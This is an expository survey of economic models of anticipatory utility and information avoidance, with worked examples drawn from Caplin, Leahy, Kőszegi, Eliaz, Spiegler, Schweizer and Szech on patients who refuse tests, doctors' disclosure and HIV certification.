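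In Caplin and Leahy's additive model, a and b must be equal, because her mood while waiting can't depend on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. K is then a straight line, so she doesn't care whether she takes the test. The additive model can explain a refusal only if mood itself is a concave function of belief, as it was for the walker with the −10p² term. Caplin suggests that this is common in medicine, because people can live with average beliefs but not with a very bad truth.

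### The dispute over the substitution axiom

Caplin and Leahy's use of expected utility depends on the substitution axiom, which is essentially the independence axiom from Wakker's argument. It implies that someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a half-and-half mixture of A and B to B. Caplin considers the axiom "as reasonable as ever" when the prizes are psychological. The Bonn economist Robin Pope has argued for decades that rationality does not require it once people care about what they know and when they know it.

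Pope and Selten illustrate her view with a patient who has a rare nerve disease. In 50 months it will blind him (45 per cent), destroy his sense of balance (45 per cent) or do him no harm (10 per cent), and he will find out which after 46 months. A treatment would remove the danger to his balance but raise the risk of blindness to 90 per cent. He would slightly prefer a 90 per cent risk of losing his balance to a 90 per cent risk of blindness. Going untreated is a half-and-half mixture of those two prospects, so by the substitution axiom he should refuse the treatment. Pope and Selten think he could reasonably accept it, because he would then know what to prepare for and could start learning Braille.

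The example works against Kreps and Porteus, who apply the axiom to lotteries over physical outcomes. Pope and Selten concede that it fails against Caplin and Leahy, who apply it to mental states. Invented numbers show why. Suppose blindness is worth −100 and loss of balance −98, and waiting lowers the patient's utility by 20 if he knows which disability to expect and by 35 if he doesn't. With the treatment he gets −90 − 20 = −110. Without it he gets −89.1 − 35 = −124.1, so he takes the treatment. A 90 per cent risk of losing his balance would be worth −88.2 − 20 = −108.2, which he slightly prefers to the treatment, as the example requires. He doesn't violate the axiom, because not knowing which disability to expect is a separate mental state, not a mixture of the other two. The usual reason for rejecting the axiom is that mixing two lotteries creates a feeling that neither had alone. If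 the description of the prizes already includes every such feeling, mixing the lotteries can't create a new one.

Pope and Selten have other objections that still apply, including that the weights in the mixture can't be genuine probabilities. A coin toss that decided between A and B would have to come before A and B were settled, but the axiom doesn't specify when it happens. Caplin and Leahy could reply that the coin lands before the first period begins, before anyone has had time to feel anything. Pope rejects this kind of reply, arguing that even a momentary delay is a delay. For most practical purposes, though, a moment's suspense is small enough to ignore.

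A more serious objection is that the axiom requires preferences over lotteries that nobody could face. In Caplin's example, a person thinks a state has a 50 per cent chance when the actual chance is 90 per cent. No one can choose this for herself, because she would have to know the real odds and not believe them. Caplin accepts this and treats such preferences as thought experiments in the spirit of Savage. He adds that another person might be able to create the situation, as a doctor could by withholding a result. The thought experiments make sense, but we can't observe people making these choices, so the axiom is harder to test here than when the prizes are sums of money.

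Pope and Selten would rather abandon the axioms and list the satisfactions that matter in each decision, including those that depend on what the person knows at each stage. Their approach, which Pope calls the Stages of Knowledge Ahead Theory, deliberately leaves out a rule for combining these satisfactions. It can describe the patient well, but it can't predict what he will do without such a rule.

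To add u₁ and u₂ together, Caplin and Leahy also need an axiom that Pope and Selten call by no means obvious. Suppose one lottery gives a patient an even chance of calm followed by health or anxiety followed by illness. Another gives her an even chance of calm followed by illness or anxiety followed by health. Each mental state is equally likely in both lotteries, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks illness is worse after high hopes will not be indifferent. This axiom, more than the substitution axiom, excludes disappointment from the model.

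The additive form is less restrictive than it may seem. Loewenstein asked 37 students whether they would have dinner at a fancy French restaurant this weekend or next, and 84 per cent chose to wait. But when he added a lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, 57 per cent wanted the French dinner this weekend. Adding up separate utilities for each weekend's meal can't produce this reversal, but adding up utilities for each weekend's state of mind can, because a student expecting lobster on the third weekend already has something to look forward to on the second.

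### A later self who ignores past anxiety

Suppose the agent will choose in the second period between a sure 50 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 120. Her second-period utility is the amount she receives. In the first period she suffers anxiety worth −15 if she expects to gamble and none if she expects to take the 50.

Her later self's preferences don't depend on how she felt earlier, so we can start with the later choice and work backwards. The later self compares 60 with 50 and gambles. The earlier self foresees this and spends the first period worrying, which leaves her with 60 − 15 = 45. If she could bind herself to the sure option, she would have 50, so she would pay up to 5 for a binding commitment, although both selves value the money equally.

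The two selves disagree because the anxiety is over by the time the later self chooses. Kőszegi points out that such a conflict can arise even if both selves have the same utility function. Suppose the later self minds the earlier anxiety as much as the earlier self did. She compares 60 − 15 with 50 − 15 and still gambles. The earlier self can't calm down by resolving to take the 50 either, because she can predict that she will break the resolution.

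Loewenstein had noticed a similar conflict over pleasure, which he called reverse time inconsistency. A person puts off a treat to savour it, and when the day comes she has the same reason to put it off again. His example is children who hoard their Halloween sweets until they go stale. He argues that the delays usually end because a person who keeps breaking her plans stops believing them and then has nothing to savour. Caplin mentions people who bet on their favourite to heighten the anticipation. Such a person might well want her stake back just before the event starts, when she has already had most of the benefit.

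The later self ranks lotteries by their expected utility, X = E[u₂(z₂)], while the earlier self ranks them by X plus her feelings while waiting. The two rankings agree for every possible choice if and only if the earlier self's total depends on the lottery only through X and increases with X. The total is then h(X) with h increasing, which is the Kreps–Porteus formula. Kőszegi proves a more general version. If an agent with anticipatory feelings is time-consistent, and her past expectations don't interact with the value of later outcomes, then under a mild technical condition she behaves as Kreps and Porteus describe. Their agents are the time-consistent special case, and the general model of psychological expected utility produces inconsistency.

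The two selves' preferences are consistent if the anxiety is replaced with a good mood worth 10√X. The sure 50 is then worth 50 + 70.7 = 120.7 to the earlier self, and the gamble is worth 60 + 77.5 = 137.5. Both selves prefer the gamble. If it were too late to switch, the earlier self would still rather not hear the result early, because hearing it would lower her average value to 60 + ½ × 109.5 = 114.8.

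Unlike the heir, the anxious woman wants information. Suppose only uncertainty worries her, and someone offers to tell her in the first period whether the gamble would pay. She would take the gamble if it was going to pay 120 and the sure 50 if it wasn't, for an average of 85 without any anxiety. The heir avoids information despite having consistent preferences, so belief-based utility can lead someone to refuse free information without any conflict between present and future selves. It doesn't rule out such a conflict, though, since the woman's preferences are inconsistent.

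### Anxious savers and small chances

Caplin and Leahy illustrated the model with an example from portfolio theory. Shares have historically earned considerably more than safe bonds, and economists have had difficulty explaining the size of this difference, called the equity premium, by ordinary risk aversion. People who own shares also have to live with not knowing what they will be worth. Suppose a bond pays 100 and a share pays either 80 or 130, with equal chances. A saver who cares only about her average wealth would buy the share, which pays 105 on average. If the worry of holding the share is as bad for her as losing 8, she would buy it only if it paid more than 108 on average, so she buys the bond.

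This saver would show no risk aversion in an experiment with bets that paid out immediately, because she would have no time to worry. So anxiety could add to the equity premium without appearing in such tests. Caplin and Leahy used their example to illustrate how anticipation could affect asset prices, and ten years later Caplin still posed the connection as a question. The premium alone can't show whether anxiety contributes to it, since ordinary risk aversion raises it too.

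Caplin and Leahy quote a draft of *Risk as Feelings*, a review by Loewenstein and three colleagues, which claims that anxiety responds more to the possibility of a bad outcome than to its probability. The experiment with delays of up to 15 seconds fits this claim, since subjects who received a shock on only half the trials chose much the same delays as those who received one every time.

If the claim is right, it counts against Pope and Selten's assumption that the timing of news must stop mattering as an outcome becomes almost certain, because a tiny remaining risk would still cause worry. It also affects who will want information. Suppose a patient who might have an illness loses 15 units of utility to worry, however likely the illness is. She would lose 40 if she knew she had it and nothing if she knew she didn't. With a 10 per cent risk, she would lose 4 on average by taking a conclusive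 test, which is less than the 15 she loses to worry, so she takes it. With a 50 per cent risk, she would lose 20 on average, and she would rather not know. A test that could only reduce a 10 per cent risk to 2 per cent would not reassure her at all.

Worry also depends on attention, and precautions can draw attention to a danger. Caplin bases a small model of this on the work of the communication scholar Kim Witte, who proposed that frightening health messages lead some people to protect themselves and others to stop listening. In Caplin's version, fear is the probability of the illness multiplied by its severity and by the attention the person gives it. Suppose a daily pill would reduce a woman's risk of an illness from 10 to 6 per cent. If taking it makes her think about the illness twice as much, her fear rises by a fifth, from 10 to 2 × 6 = 12. A more intense campaign would then make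 her less willing to take the pill. If the pill cut the risk to 2 per cent, the same campaign would make her more willing to take it.

Investors can manage their attention in a similar way. Caplin and Leahy remark that some may avoid looking at how their investments are doing, and Caplin later proposed studying how often people check their assets as the stock market rises and falls. An investor who doesn't open a statement after a bad month gives up the chance to adjust her holdings, but she can still hope that her shares did better than the market.

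## Models of patients who avoid useful tests, 2003 to 2018

A patient who avoids a test may miss treatment she needs, so a model of her choice has to include the trade-off between her fear and her health. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, represented this trade-off in a short model based on psychological expected utility. He wanted to explain why many people at high risk of cancer turn down free genetic tests, and why others wait months before showing a doctor a symptom they know to be serious.

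In the model, the diagnosis s is the best health the patient can reach with the right treatment. A treatment t that doesn't suit the diagnosis costs her l(s, t), so her later health is s − l(s, t). While she waits, her utility is

u(E[s − l(s, t) | what she knows]),

where u is increasing. As in the Kreps–Porteus formula, her beliefs matter only through one number, here her expected health, and she is information-averse if u is concave. Kőszegi doesn't add a separate term for the health she eventually has, because u can include it without changing any of her choices.

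Before choosing a treatment, she can take a free and accurate test. If she takes it, she picks the right treatment and her expected utility is E[u(s)]. If she doesn't, she picks t*, the treatment with the smallest expected loss, and gets u(E[s − l(s, t*)]). She refuses the test if

u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t*)]).

The left-hand side is what she loses by knowing the diagnosis, and the right-hand side is what she gains from better treatment. Both sides include u(E[s]), the utility of a patient who gets the right treatment and never learns the diagnosis. The term therefore doesn't affect her decision, but we need it to separate the two effects.

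### A patient who refuses a useful test

Suppose the patient's best attainable health is equally likely to be 0 or 100. The wrong treatment lowers her health by 20 whichever diagnosis she has, so if she chooses without knowing the diagnosis, she loses 10 on average. Her utility u(x) equals her expected health x when x is at least 40. Below 40, each point of expected health she loses lowers her utility by 3 points, so u(x) = 40 − 3(40 − x).

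- If she takes the test, she will feel either u(0) = −80 or u(100) = 100, which averages 10.
- If she refuses it, her expected health is 50 − 10 = 40, and u(40) = 40.
- If a doctor could give her the right treatment without telling her the diagnosis, her expected health would be 50, and u(50) = 50.

Acting on the diagnosis is therefore worth 50 − 40 = +10 to her, and knowing it is worth 10 − 50 = −40. The test always has both effects, so it would leave her 30 worse off and she refuses it. Good's theorem holds for the +10 but doesn't cover the −40, which comes from the belief alone.

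None of her later choices would conflict with this plan, because u is increasing, as h was for the heir. Without the test, both treatments give her an expected health of 40, and she can't do better with what she knows. If she overhears the result, she will pick the treatment that matches it, as she would have wanted in advance. This gives her 0 instead of −20 after bad news and 100 instead of 80 after good news. If someone offers her the test again the next day, she will compare the same 10 and 40. If treatment could safely wait until the end of the anxious period, she would plan to take the test then, as the heir would. Her utility in the meantime would be 50.

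Her refusal depends on how much more bad news hurts than good news pleases. If points below 40 counted one and a half times instead of three times, her expected utility from the test would be exactly 40 and she would be indifferent. Her refusal also depends on how much health she loses by being treated without a test result. If that loss rose from 10 to more than 20, her expected health without the test would fall below 30, her utility would fall below 10, and she would take the test.

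More fearful patients would refuse the test even when blind treatment does more harm, but Kőszegi shows that every patient takes it, whatever the shape of u, if blind treatment would lower her expected health to 0. That is the level she would have with the worst diagnosis and the right treatment, so even the worst news can't make her feel worse than she already does. If blind treatment is less harmful than that, a fearful enough patient would still refuse, because Kőszegi sets no limit on how bad the worst news can feel.

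### When fear should not keep patients away

Kőszegi also finds situations in which even an information-averse patient would want to know. The simplest is when every possible diagnosis has a complete cure. Someone with diarrhoea may have food poisoning or a virus, but will recover fully from either with the right care. Her best attainable health is the same whatever the test shows, so neither result is bad news. The left-hand side of the inequality is therefore zero, and she takes the test to get better treatment. Anxiety in this model also can't stop anyone from washing their hands or putting on sunscreen, since people can take these precautions without learning anything about their health. In Caplin's model of attention, however, fear can stop a woman from taking a daily preventive pill, because the pill reminds her of the illness.

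Kőszegi's first theorem is that a patient always wants news that can change her expectations by only a small enough amount. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so she is almost indifferent to the news itself. Suppose the news will move her expected health up or down by d, that the curve of u means anxiety lowers her utility by 0.01d², and that better treatment raises it by 0.1d. When d is 40, she loses 16 and gains 4, so she refuses the news. When d is 5, she loses 0.25 and gains 0.5, so she accepts it, because the anxiety shrinks faster than the benefit as d shrinks.

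The theorem can fail where u has a kink, because u is not close to a straight line there, even over very small changes. In the example, the patient's u has a kink at 40. If her expected health with the right treatment were 40 and the news could move it by 1 either way, she would lose 1 in anxiety, which might still exceed the benefit of better treatment. An increasing function has so few kinks of this kind that a randomly chosen starting point would miss them, so Kőszegi claims the result for almost all starting points.

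In Kőszegi's model, fear keeps patients away only when the news could be serious. A woman may visit the doctor about an inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer but stay at home with a lump. In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, by contrast, a more worrying symptom is a stronger reason to see a doctor. Kőszegi mentions a report that women whose breast symptoms were getting worse delayed longer than those whose symptoms were stable. This fits the model, but he says he doesn't regard such findings as support for its more specific predictions.

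In his second theorem, Kőszegi proves that, under certain conditions, a patient who is willing to see some doctor prefers a more accurate one, so she goes to the best doctor available or to none. Otherwise, the model might imply that patients who fear information deliberately choose an incompetent doctor who will tell them less, which hardly anyone seems to do. The conditions are that possible diagnoses follow a normal distribution, that a bad doctor adds normally distributed noise, that the loss from a wrong treatment is proportional to the size of the error, and that the patient is equally averse to information at every level of expected health. The last condition makes u exponential, with a constant r that measures the aversion.

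For example, suppose the diagnosis has a standard deviation of 10, each unit of error in treatment reduces health by one unit, and r is 0.12. A patient treated without any information about the diagnosis loses about 8 units of health on average. If a doctor removes a share x of the variance, the expected error falls to about 8√(1 − x). The harm from anxiety, measured in units of health, is r/2 times the variance removed, or 6x.

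| Share of variance removed | Gain from better treatment | Cost in anxiety | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.3 | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| Three quarters | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Nine tenths | 5.5 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| All | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

As the doctor becomes more accurate, the gain from better treatment accelerates, while the loss from anxiety rises at a constant rate. Once the net gain is positive, it keeps growing with accuracy. If r were 0.2, the anxiety loss from a perfect diagnosis would be 10 and the patient would avoid all doctors. Kőszegi explains the result by treating the better doctor as the first doctor plus a small extra piece of news, and small pieces of news cause little anxiety. As the table shows, though, a patient may refuse a little information about a large uncertainty, because treatment changes based on partial information can go in the wrong direction.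 The first theorem applies only when the patient has little uncertainty to begin with.

### When partial information is best

Kőszegi's second theorem can fail when its conditions are not met. In *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information* (Barigozzi and Levaggi 2008), the patient can choose how accurate her information will be, from useless to perfect, and sometimes prefers something in between. The model has two equally likely outcomes, and the harm from a wrong treatment is the square of the error, so a slightly wrong treatment does almost no harm. In Kőszegi's theorems, even small errors matter.

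With this change, the first theorem no longer holds. Halving the size of the possible news reduces both the anxiety it causes and the benefit from better treatment to about a quarter. The size of the news alone therefore doesn't determine which effect is larger, and a sufficiently averse patient will refuse even trivial information.

The second theorem also depends on the shape of u. Barigozzi and Levaggi use a power function, which becomes very steep as expected health approaches zero. In one of their examples, the outcomes are 0.55 and 0.023 and u(x) is proportional to x^0.6. The patient prefers a perfect test to no test, but she most prefers a test that is right a little over 90 per cent of the time. If the exponent is 0.58, which makes her slightly more averse, she most prefers a test that is right about 80 per cent of the time, and she prefers no test to a perfect one. An imperfect test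 lets her improve her treatment and still leaves some hope after a bad result.

The two models are compatible because they make different assumptions about treatment errors and fear. But Barigozzi and Levaggi's example is fragile. The best test raises the first patient's utility by less than half of 1 per cent over the perfect test, and their simulations needed the worse outcome to be close to zero. If treatment errors greatly reduce utility, their patient also wants to know everything or nothing.

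In both models, less accurate information has noise in both directions, so good and bad news become equally unreliable. Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, asked what test a patient would choose if the noise could take any form. Their main case is Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness that usually begins around the age of 40. The child of one affected parent has a 50 per cent risk. A genetic test can predict the disease almost perfectly, and the result helps in planning a career, a family or a pension.

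Let b be the probability the patient assigns to being healthy. Her total utility V(b) combines a concave part for anticipation with a convex part for the value of good planning. If a test will move her to one of two beliefs, her expected utility from it is the height, at her prior belief, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on V. The best test is the one whose line is highest there. Schweizer and Szech prove that she never needs a test with more than two possible results.

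Schweizer and Szech then assume that fear dominates when the patient is pessimistic and planning dominates when she is optimistic, so V bends downwards at first and upwards later. The highest line now runs from some belief b_t to certainty of health, so good news is conclusive but bad news lowers her hope only to b_t. If her hope is already at or below b_t, she wants no test. They offer this as a reply to the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, who argued that anticipatory feelings can't explain why optimistic patients seek tests that pessimistic ones avoid.

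For example, let V(b) = 2.25√b − b(1 − b), where b is the patient's probability of being healthy, the first term is utility from anticipation, and the second is the loss from planning under uncertainty. Then b_t is 0.25. For a patient with a 50 per cent risk, the best test gives a clean result to two thirds of the people who are healthy and an inconclusive result to everyone else. She has a one-in-three chance of a clean result, which tells her she is healthy. An inconclusive result lowers her chance of being healthy from 50 to 25 per cent. Her expected utility is 1.375 with this test, 1.341 with no test, and 1.125 with a precise test, so if the clinic offers only the precise test, she will decline it.

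Schweizer and Szech point out that a laboratory could produce such results by mixing blood samples. Suppose two people each have a 50 per cent risk of carrying the mutation. If their mixed sample does not contain it, both are healthy. If it does, each still has a one-in-three chance of being healthy. In the example, the mixed test is worth 1.370 to the patient, almost as much as the ideal test. No one holds a more precise result that the patient might later be tempted to ask for. Schweizer and Szech propose offering such tests alongside the precise one.

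Coarse bad news doesn't help everyone. The patient who got 10 from an accurate test and 40 from refusing would get 25 from a mixed sample, so she would still refuse. Her total utility is concave at every belief, so good news can never make up for the fear. A preference for coarse tests also wouldn't prove that someone has the usual anticipatory feelings, because Schweizer and Szech show that it can also arise if people overweight the step from 90 to 100 per cent compared with the step from 50 to 60.

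### Encouraging people to take an HIV test

Caplin and Eliaz (2003), in *AIDS Policy and Psychology*, had already used coarse bad news for a different purpose, to protect other people. They started from a proposal by the economists Tomas Philipson and Richard Posner for cards certifying that the holder doesn't have HIV. If everyone took the test, healthy people could choose partners with cards and the virus would stop spreading. But Philipson and Posner suspected that fear would keep many people from getting tested.

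The model has three people who don't know whether they are infected. Each decides whether to take a test, and those who test healthy get a public certificate. Each then decides whether to accept only certified partners. The following numbers satisfy the conditions Caplin and Eliaz set. Each person has a 10 per cent risk of infection. A match adds 1 to utility, infection subtracts 8, and the anxiety of being certain one is infected subtracts 20. If someone's credence that they are infected rises only a fraction of the way from 10 per cent to certainty, anxiety subtracts 20 times the square of that fraction.

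An accurate test then adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 in expected anxiety, more than any match is worth, so nobody takes it. Untested people still match with each other, because a match adds 0.72 in expected harm to health and 0.2 in anxiety, a total of less than 1. In 18 per cent of matches, one partner infects the other.

Caplin and Eliaz propose giving certificates to only some of the healthy people who test (two thirds, with these numbers) and never to anyone infected. A person who tests and gets no certificate then has only a 25 per cent chance of being infected, so the expected anxiety from testing falls from 2 to about 0.22. Everyone now insists on a certified partner, so testing gives a person a 43 per cent chance of a match, compared with no chance for someone who doesn't test. As a result, everybody tests, only certified people match, and there are no new infections.

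The policy's drawback is that a third of healthy people who test get no certificate and therefore no partner. Caplin and Eliaz also describe a more elaborate scheme that certifies people in pairs with the same result, including pairs who are both infected. It arranges a match every time without spreading the virus and causes less anxiety, but it would fail if anyone's status leaked, because the others could work out their own.

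The numbers show only that the policy is possible. Caplin and Eliaz say they didn't choose their assumptions for realism, and they don't rule out other equilibria of the three-person game in which infections continue. The most practical difficulty is that a kind doctor wouldn't follow the rules, because the doctor would want to give a healthy, anxious patient the certificate. If every doctor did this, the lack of a certificate would again mean infection, and people would stop getting tested. Caplin and Eliaz suggest leaving the decision to a machine.

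They also observe that the same choices could come from a love of surprise rather than a fear of bad news. A patient who enjoys suspense would also avoid the test, but a kind doctor would then have no reason to break the rules. So we can't predict a kind doctor's behavior from the patient's choices alone.

### What a caring doctor should disclose

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much an expert who cares about someone's feelings should tell that person. They show that no utility function inferred from choices in the standard way can provide the answer.

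Two hypothetical patients show the difficulty. The first values good health at 100 and has no feelings about her beliefs. The second values good health at only 40 when it comes, but while she waits she also enjoys hope worth 60 times the probability she assigns to being healthy. If both assign probability b to being healthy, each has an expected utility of 100b, so they will make the same choice about every test and treatment.

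Suppose a doctor knows that the patient is ill, but the patient still thinks she has a one-half chance of being healthy. Telling the truth early doesn't change the first patient's utility but lowers the second's by 30. The doctor needs to know how good it is to be ill and hopeful, and Caplin accepts that this is one of the states nobody can choose for herself. In lecture slides, Leahy (2017) describes the choice as between telling a person the truth and leaving them with an illusion. Psychological expected utility can rank the two because its prizes are states of mind, but the doctor would still have to learn about the patient's feelings in some way other than observing her choices, perhaps by asking her.

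Even a doctor who thinks silence is kinder may be unable to stay silent. Kőszegi's *Emotional Agency* (2006) extends Caplin and Leahy's analysis of a doctor who can prove a diagnosis but can't prove anything by staying silent. Suppose a patient's future health is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, she has no treatment to choose, and she knows the doctor has seen the result.

1. If the doctor never spoke, the patient would expect 50. So a doctor who sees 75 or 100 will show her the result to cheer her up.
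2. Silence now means 0, 25 or 50, and she expects 25. A doctor who sees 50 will therefore show it too.
3. Silence now means 0 or 25, and she expects 12.5. A doctor who sees 25 will show it.
4. Only 0 is left, so a silent doctor gives the diagnosis away.

The patient learns everything, although an information-averse patient would have been happier on average if the doctor had promised to say nothing. A doctor who does what is kindest in each case would break that promise, so it would have to be made binding, for example by using a machine or a mixed blood sample.

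Kőszegi shows that the doctor still withholds some results if the patient doesn't know whether the doctor has one, because silence could then mean that there is nothing to report. In the same example, suppose there is an even chance that the doctor has no result. A doctor who has one reveals it if it is 50 or above and hides it if it is 0 or 25, and a patient who hears nothing expects about 39. When the patient also has to choose a treatment, the doctor may disclose very bad news too, to prevent a dangerous mistake, and withhold only mediocre news.

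Often the doctor can't prove what they tell the patient. Kőszegi finds that the doctor can then communicate little more than a recommended treatment, and has a reason to recommend the one that patients associate with a good prognosis. A doctor might recommend treating an advanced cancer to give the patient hope, even though the treatment won't help her. But patients who understand this motive discount the advice. They end up with worse treatment, and also with less hope on average, because their hopes depend on the health they can expect. Both outcomes get worse the more the doctor cares about patients' feelings.

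A doctor who could commit to an honest policy would do better with the same few words. Elliot Lipnowski and Laurent Mathevet show in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (2018) that giving only a recommendation is the best policy for someone who dislikes information but has a use for it. More detail would add to her distress without improving her choice. How much distress this policy spares her depends on how many diagnoses share a treatment. If moderate and severe forms of an illness both call for surgery, a patient who hears only "have the operation" can still hope for the moderate form. The patient with two possible diagnoses and a different treatment for each would work out her diagnosis from the recommendation. She could reach the utility of 50 only if she couldn't tell which treatment she was getting.

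## The objection that utility from beliefs explains too little, from 2006

The models of patients assume a feeling, such as fear of a bad diagnosis, and predict which tests someone with that feeling would take. In *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) started instead from familiar patterns in how people choose between sources of information, and asked whether any feelings about beliefs could produce them. For several patterns, they proved that none could if the person updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

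One of their cases is a patient who wants accurate tests when she is fairly sure she is healthy and avoids them when she is fairly sure she is ill. Another is a student who prefers a slightly too kind thesis adviser to an honest one, and an honest adviser to a harsh one. Both seem to be protecting their feelings, so a theory of utility from beliefs should be able to explain their choices.

### One function for feelings and actions

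Eliaz and Spiegler treat a source of information, which they call a signal, as a lottery over posteriors. If a signal moves the agent to posterior qₖ with probability πₖ, she values it at

U = Σ πₖu(qₖ),

where u is a continuous function of her beliefs. They then consider how she would rank all possible signals at every possible prior. No clinic could observe this much about a patient, and their negative results depend on it.

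The formula doesn't mention actions, but Eliaz and Spiegler show that it loses nothing by leaving them out. Suppose her utility f(s, a, q) depends on the state, her act and her posterior. When she reaches q, she picks the act with the highest expected utility, so reaching q is worth

u(q) = maxₐ Σ q(s) f(s, a, q).

The right-hand side depends only on q. For the walker whose mood subtracts 20p², u(p) is the larger of 8 and 10 − 10p, minus 20p². This u includes the practical value of the forecast. If f doesn't depend on q, the agent has no feelings about her beliefs and u is the convex function V from Good's proof. Any result about u therefore also covers models in which patients choose treatments.

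### Hope and dread can lead to the same choices

Let z be the probability the agent assigns to the state of the world we would call good. The utility function u(z) = 2z − z² rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1, while v(z) = −2z − z² falls from 0 to −3. An agent with utility u enjoys believing in the good state, and an agent with utility v dislikes it. If both start at z = ½, they value information as follows.

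| | Learning the truth | Learning nothing | Value of full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| v | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−3) = −1.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 |

They also agree about every other signal at every other prior, because v(z) = u(z) − 4z and, by the law of iterated expectations, the average of 4z over the posteriors is 4p for every signal. Eliaz and Spiegler prove this for any number of states. Subtracting Σ cᵢzᵢ from u, for any numbers cᵢ, lowers the value of every signal by Σ cᵢpᵢ, so it doesn't change any choice. We can therefore infer the curvature of u from choices between signals, but not whether u slopes up or down.

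In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a reader who hopes the left is correct about politics and one who hopes the right is correct may buy the same newspaper. Akerlof and Dickens had written that people manipulate their beliefs by choosing "sources of information likely to confirm 'desired' beliefs", which suggests that the two readers should buy different ones. Eliaz and Spiegler also imagine a patient who faces either a short life in comfort or a long one in poor health. An observer who doesn't know which of these she would rather believe she faces can't find out by watching which tests she takes.

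This limits applied research, but ordinary expected utility theory has the same limit. Suppose the walker gets 100 extra units of utility on every rainy day, whatever she does. Her V rises by 100p, but she still takes the umbrella at the same credences, and the forecast is still worth 0.6 to her. We can't tell from her interest in forecasts whether she likes rain, and few people would count that against Good's theorem. The limit is a bigger problem for a doctor who wants to know whether a patient would be happier with an illusion, but the doctor already had to ask the patient.

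### Patients who want to know only when they expect good news

Adding a linear function to u doesn't change the choices it represents, so we can subtract the straight line that joins its two ends. The resulting function, w, is 0 when the patient is certain either way. A conclusive test always makes her certain, so her expected w from taking it is 0 at every prior.

Let z be her probability of being healthy, and suppose that whenever she is at least 95 per cent sure of this, she likes a conclusive test at least as much as any other signal. One alternative at 95 per cent is a coarse test that clears her completely with probability 0.9375 and otherwise leaves her with a 20 per cent chance of being healthy. The coarse test is worth 0.0625 × w(0.2), so w(0.2) can't be positive. w(0.2) is also the value of learning nothing when she starts at 20 per cent, so she must be willing to take the conclusive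 test at 20 per cent too.

Repeating the argument with other coarse tests and starting points shows that w is not positive anywhere, so she likes conclusive tests at least as much as any other signal at every prior. If she likes them no more than any other signal when she is nearly certain, the reverse argument shows that she never likes them more. So no u can describe a patient who prefers more accurate tests whenever she is optimistic and less accurate ones whenever she is pessimistic. The result also rules out a manager who consults the staff only when fairly sure what they will say.

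The two tests in the example differ only when the first news is bad. The coarse test then stops at 20 per cent, while the conclusive test continues to a definite answer. A patient who knows she would want to stop at 20 per cent should already want a test that stops there. If she chooses the conclusive test instead, her choice conflicts with what she will want later. If the same test were offered in two stages, she would sign up for both and then refuse the second after a bad first result. A model of people who carry out their plans should exclude her, unless reaching 20 per cent through bad news feels different from starting there.

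The proof also rules out less than its informal summary suggests. It requires the optimistic patient to prefer the conclusive test to every coarser one, but a clinic usually offers her only the conclusive test or nothing. Suppose w(z) = z(1 − z)(1 − 2z), which makes the conclusive test worth 0. At 80 per cent, learning nothing is worth −0.096, so she takes the test. At 20 per cent, learning nothing is worth 0.096, so she refuses it. The model therefore produces the pattern that seemed impossible. At 80 per cent, she would most like a test that either clears her or leaves her at 25 per cent, which is worth 0.025. Schweizer and Szech's coarse tests are of this type, so a clinic could offer one alongside the conclusive test to find out whether optimistic patients want to know everything.

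### Advisers who are a little too kind

Suppose the kind adviser praises every good thesis and one in ten bad ones, the harsh adviser condemns every bad thesis and one in ten good ones, and the honest adviser is always right. The kind adviser gives good news most often, which seems a sufficient reason to choose that adviser.

But a Bayesian student discounts praise from a kind adviser. If she is 60 per cent sure that her thesis is good, she has a 60 per cent chance of praise from the honest adviser, and that praise makes her certain. She has a 64 per cent chance of praise from the kind adviser, but that praise raises her confidence only to 93.75 per cent. An adviser who praised half of all bad theses would have an 80 per cent chance of praising hers, but would raise her confidence only to 75 per cent. Eliaz and Spiegler say intuition fails here because people tend to notice that a biased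 source brings good news more often, but forget that the news is weaker evidence.

If the student prefers the kind adviser to the honest one when she is 60 per cent sure that her thesis is good, w(0.9375) must be positive. If she is 99.3 per cent sure, condemnation from the harsh adviser lowers her credence to the same 93.75 per cent, so if she prefers the honest adviser to the harsh one, w(0.9375) must be negative. No function can satisfy both conditions, however small the bias is. Eliaz and Spiegler conclude that nobody with utility over posteriors can rank the advisers this way at every prior above one half.

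The contradiction arises only with extremely confident students, however. If w(z) = z(1 − z)(2z − 1), every student between 50 and 90 per cent sure of her thesis prefers the kind adviser to the honest one and the honest one to the harsh one. The model fails only if students who are almost certain also have this preference, and it isn't obvious that they do.

### Refusals that survive the objection

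Eliaz and Spiegler accept that utility from beliefs can make someone refuse information. A concave u, such as 2z − z², makes her information-averse at every prior. They say the difficulty is in explaining attitudes to full information that vary with the prior.

In Kőszegi's theorem that patients always want small enough news, the patient accepts some news and refuses other news because the possible diagnoses differ, so the theorem is not such a case. The patient whose best attainable health is 0 or 100 refuses the test when each is equally likely. If she becomes 99 per cent sure of the better diagnosis, the test is worth 98.2 and no test 98.8, so she still refuses. Bad news is now unlikely, but it would be just as bad if it came. If the worse diagnosis meant a health of 60 instead of 0, she would take the test even at equal odds, because it would be worth 80 and no test 70. Each pair of diagnoses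 has its own u, and the result about conclusive tests applies to each pair separately.

### Changing the utility function

The argument about patients works only if a conclusive test has the same value at every prior once we subtract the straight line. That is no longer true if utility depends on the prior as well as the posterior. The patient could then dislike learning that she is ill after thinking the chance was 20 per cent in a way that she wouldn't after thinking it was 95 per cent.

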